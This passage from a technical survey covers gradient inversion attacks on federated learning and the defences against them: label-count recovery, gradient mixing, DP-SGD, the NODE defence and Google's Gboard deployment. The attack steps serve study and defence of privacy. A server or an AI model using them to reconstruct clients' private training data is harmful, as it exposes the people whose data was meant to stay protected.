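where a is the neuron's output when it is active. Dividing by a gives s. The attack then works forwards through the network:

1. Estimate the typical value of a for each neuron by running about 1,000 auxiliary images through the model, and use it to calculate the neurons' sensitivities.
2. If the last layer comes next, these are the gradients at its inputs. Each one is a sum of the logit gradients, multiplied by weights that the server knows. There are normally more features than classes, so the server can solve for the logit gradients. Any layers in between need the same calculation first.
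3. Calculate the label counts from the logit gradients and the model's average predictions, as other counting attacks do, and round the counts to whole numbers that add up to B.

For example, suppose a last layer with three features has weights of (1, 0, 1) for class 1 and (0, 1, 1) for class 2. If the gradients at the features are (−0.3, 0.3, 0), the logit gradients must be −0.3 and 0.3.

The second step is linear, so it is exact for a batch average. The first step is approximate because each example has its own value of a, and the attack uses one value for all of them. Batch size therefore matters less than how much the features and predictions vary between examples.

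Zhang and Chow tested batches of up to 512 and reported strong label recovery. But they made the model easier to attack by setting the initial weights of the final layers to random values between 0.01 and 0.2 and replacing the average pooling in ResNets with a convolution. A server that chose these settings for the attack would not be honest-but-curious in Geiping and colleagues' sense. The attack also works mainly in the first round, because encryption afterwards prevents the server from reading the last layer's updated weights.

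### Mixing gradients within a batch

In a 2024 conference paper, *Mixing Gradients in Neural Networks as a Strategy to Enhance Privacy*, Eloul, Silavong and colleagues propose making the examples in a batch harder to separate. They suggest filling each batch with examples of the same class, or replacing cross-entropy with squared error.

When two images with different labels reach the last layer of an untrained ten-class model, the row for the first image's class has sensitivities of −0.9 for that image and 0.1 for the other. Dividing that row's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives 1.125 times the first image's features minus 0.125 times the second's, which is close to a copy of the first. If the labels are the same, both sensitivities are −0.9 in the row for that class and 0.1 in the others, so every row gives the average of the two images' features. Squared error has a similar blending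 effect because the sensitivities of different examples are closer in size.

Either change made recovery rare in batches of four and six handwritten digits on a single-layer model, with little loss of accuracy. The protection weakened on convolutional networks as Eloul and colleagues added filters, and they warn that large ResNets will be more vulnerable. Their tests used gradient matching with L-BFGS. Mixing makes gradient matching harder but doesn't remove the data from the gradient. SPEAR also doesn't depend on the examples having different labels.

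Using one class per batch also protects the inputs but exposes the labels. With cross-entropy, only one class has a negative logit gradient, so the attacker learns the label of every example. For a hospital, this could reveal that all the patients in a batch have the same disease.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what even an attacker who knows all the other examples can learn. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set of possible outputs S. A training method M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

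$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller ε makes the two datasets harder to tell apart, and δ is a small probability that the limit fails. The usual method for neural networks, DP-SGD, changes each training step as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for every example.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
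3. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each entry of the sum.
4. Divide by B.

After clipping, one example can change the sum by at most C, however unusual the example is and whatever parameters the server has sent. If the client clips and adds the noise, the guarantee therefore also holds against a malicious server. Noise that the server adds after receiving the gradients protects the data only from people who see the finished model.

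Clients can split the noise that differential privacy requires if they use secure aggregation, so that the server sees only the sum of their updates. When 100 clients each add independent noise of the same size, the standard deviation of the total is ten times that of one client's noise. Each client can therefore add noise with a tenth of the standard deviation it would need alone.

Wainakh and colleagues estimated an ε of about 11.5 for 100 rounds of training in which clients clipped their gradients and added noise with σ = 0.1. That figure probably covers the combined update of the 100 clients in each round, because the same noise gives an ε of nearly 100 after one round for a single client's gradient clipped to 1. LLG, however, attacked individual gradients. The defence stopped it only with a clipping limit of 1 and batches larger than 16, and the model's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 52.4%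 or less. Limits of 5 and 10 kept accuracy at 86.1% and 89% but did not stop the attack.

#### How batch size enters

The noise on the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B. With σ = 5 and C = 1, this is 0.077 for a batch of 65 and 0.00077 for a batch of 6,500. Larger batches therefore give the same protection in each step with much less damage to the model.

A larger batch also uses each example more often. If the client draws batches at random from N examples, each example has a chance of q = B/N of taking part in a step. When q is small, ε after T steps grows roughly in proportion to

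$$\frac{q\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}$$

For a fixed number of passes over the data, T is proportional to 1/q, so ε grows with √q/σ. If the batch size quadruples, σ has to double to keep ε the same. The noise on the average still halves, because the numerator of σC/B doubles while the denominator quadruples. The benefit eventually runs out, since larger batches also mean fewer training steps.

This calculation gives a stronger privacy guarantee because it assumes the attacker doesn't know which clients took part in each step. A server that chooses the participants knows this, so a guarantee against it requires more noise or a limit on how often each client takes part.

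#### What the guarantee covers

The definition gives a simple limit on reconstruction. Suppose an attacker who never saw the output could guess the private example, to within some chosen accuracy, with probability p. Seeing the output can raise that probability to at most

$$e^{\varepsilon}p+\delta$$

With ε = 1, an attacker's chance of success can grow at most 2.7-fold, plus δ. With ε = 11.5, it can grow almost 99,000-fold. For a photograph that the attacker would otherwise guess once in a billion tries, this still limits the chance to about 1 in 10,000, plus δ. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, there is no guarantee, so the same ε can protect an input well but its label poorly.

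The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each record is a single photograph, a phone with 500 pictures of the same dog can still reveal the dog and the approximate label counts. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes user-level privacy, which covers everything a person contributes, as often a natural fit for phones because each device already holds one user's data.

Ren and Zhang prove another kind of bound, on the distance between a reconstruction and the original. For a network with m parameters, whose gradient changes by at most l for each unit of change in the input, the error is with high probability at least about

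$$\frac{\sigma C\sqrt{m}}{l}$$

The noise moves the gradient by about σC√m, so an input whose gradient exactly matches the noisy one must be at least σC√m/l from the original. However, the proof assumes that every possible gradient comes from some input. A CIFAR image has only 3,072 values, so its gradients can vary in at most 3,072 independent directions around any point, even in a network with a million parameters. An attacker who looks for the closest match instead of an exact one can ignore noise in the other directions, which reduces the noise about 18-fold. The real minimum error may therefore be much lower than the bound.

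A larger batch makes this filtering less effective. Changing the pixels of 64 images can move the gradient in up to 196,608 directions, and filtering then reduces the noise only about twofold.

### Noise at right angles to the gradient

Noise of a fixed size disrupts training most in the late stages, when the gradients are small. In November 2026, Ren and Zhang proposed a defence called NODE (near orthogonal gradient projection), in which the noise shrinks along with the gradient. The client draws random noise, removes the part that points along the gradient, and scales the rest so that the sum of noise and gradient has a fixed cosine similarity α with the true gradient. The noise is 4.9 times as long as the gradient for α = 0.2, and almost ten times as long for α = 0.1. Because the sum still contains the original gradient, training moves in the right direction on average.

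On CIFAR-10, they measured the following accuracies and SSIM scores, where a lower score means better protection:

| Defence | Model accuracy | Geiping and colleagues' attack | CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.470 | 0.987 |
| 90% pruning | 89.7% | 0.037 | 0.851 |
| DP-SGD, noise of 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.421 | 0.944 |
| DP-SGD, noise of 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.046 | 0.293 |
| Soteria | 89.2% | 0.189 | 0.412 |
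| NODE, α = 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.031 | 0.242 |

Soteria masks parts of the gradient in the last fully connected layer. With α = 0.1, NODE lowered CI-Net's score to 0.079 and reduced accuracy by about one more percentage point. On chest X-rays, the results for NODE were similar, but Soteria gave no protection against CI-Net, which scored 0.962 with Soteria and 0.951 without it.

NODE therefore offers the best balance in this table, but its formal guarantee is doubtful. Ren and Zhang state that it has the same privacy budget as DP-SGD, under a condition on the size of individual gradients. Their published algorithm can't provide that budget. With α = 0.2, a gradient of length 2 always produces a vector of length 10. If replacing one example changes the gradient's length to 2.1, the vector has length 10.5. The two datasets can never produce the same output, so no finite ε bounds the difference between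 them.

An attacker who knows α and the other B − 1 examples can use this to check a guess about the last one. The correct guess gives a gradient of exactly the right length, at exactly the right angle to the shared vector. A larger batch makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them. None of the five attacks in the experiments was designed to use this information.

### Official guidance and deployed systems

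Regulators treat federated learning as one safeguard among several. The European Union's TechDispatch, written jointly by the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data protection agency, warns developers not to assume that gradients are anonymous. According to the document, reconstruction is complicated and will work for only a fraction of the training data, and organisations should assess the risk case by case when they design a system. It suggests protections including secure aggregation, differential privacy and secure hardware, along with ordinary security measures, since "no PET [privacy-enhancing technology] is a silver bullet". The document describes the technology and does not set out the Supervisor's official policy.

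The UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) points out that federated learning doesn't stop personal information from leaking through its output, and suggests combining it with differential privacy. It also recommends data protection impact assessments to identify the risks and choose suitable protections.

Google has used federated learning for years to train the language models behind its Android keyboard, Gboard. Phones used to compute gradients and protect them with secure aggregation and distributed noise. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a replacement in which phones no longer send gradients. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it to a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a server's hardware that even the operator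 cannot read. The decryption keys work only for programs on a public list, so outsiders can check how a program adds noise before it releases a model.

This reverses the original idea that data should never leave the device. It removes the individual gradients that most inversion attacks need, but people must trust the hardware instead. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure hardware has known weaknesses. *How to DP-fy Your Data* cites the fragility and overhead of the cryptographic approach as the reason for such a change.

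Google still relies on large batches. Each training round of its English model combines data from 6,500 devices. The old system could use only devices available at the time, and one device might take part up to eight times over 5,000 rounds. The new system collects the data first and spaces out each device's turns. With 11.8 million uploads, it can run about 1,800 rounds before reusing any device, so no device takes part more than three times. For the same privacy guarantee, this cut the noise multiplier, σ, from 9.54 to 5.16.

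Daly and colleagues also calculated that the ratio of B to σ improves as the number of devices per round rises and the total amount of work stays fixed. However, the ratio drops suddenly whenever the total work grows enough that some device has to take part one more time. They don't claim any extra privacy from random sampling, because the operator can currently see which encrypted uploads each round uses.

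In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model from the new system matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. The new model's privacy loss was about a third of the existing model's, at 0.215 compared with 0.641 on the zCDP scale. With δ at one in ten billion, the standard conversion gives an ε of about 4.7 instead of 8.3. The limit on how much an attacker's chance of a correct guess can grow falls from about 4,000-fold to about 100-fold. Few organisations could copy this result because it depends on millions of devices. The models were also small, with at most 10 million parameters.

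Neither the TechDispatch nor Google's paper reports a gradient inversion attack on a live system, and the experiments described in earlier sections used data the researchers already had. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because clients cannot detect an attack by a server that only analyses the gradients it receives.
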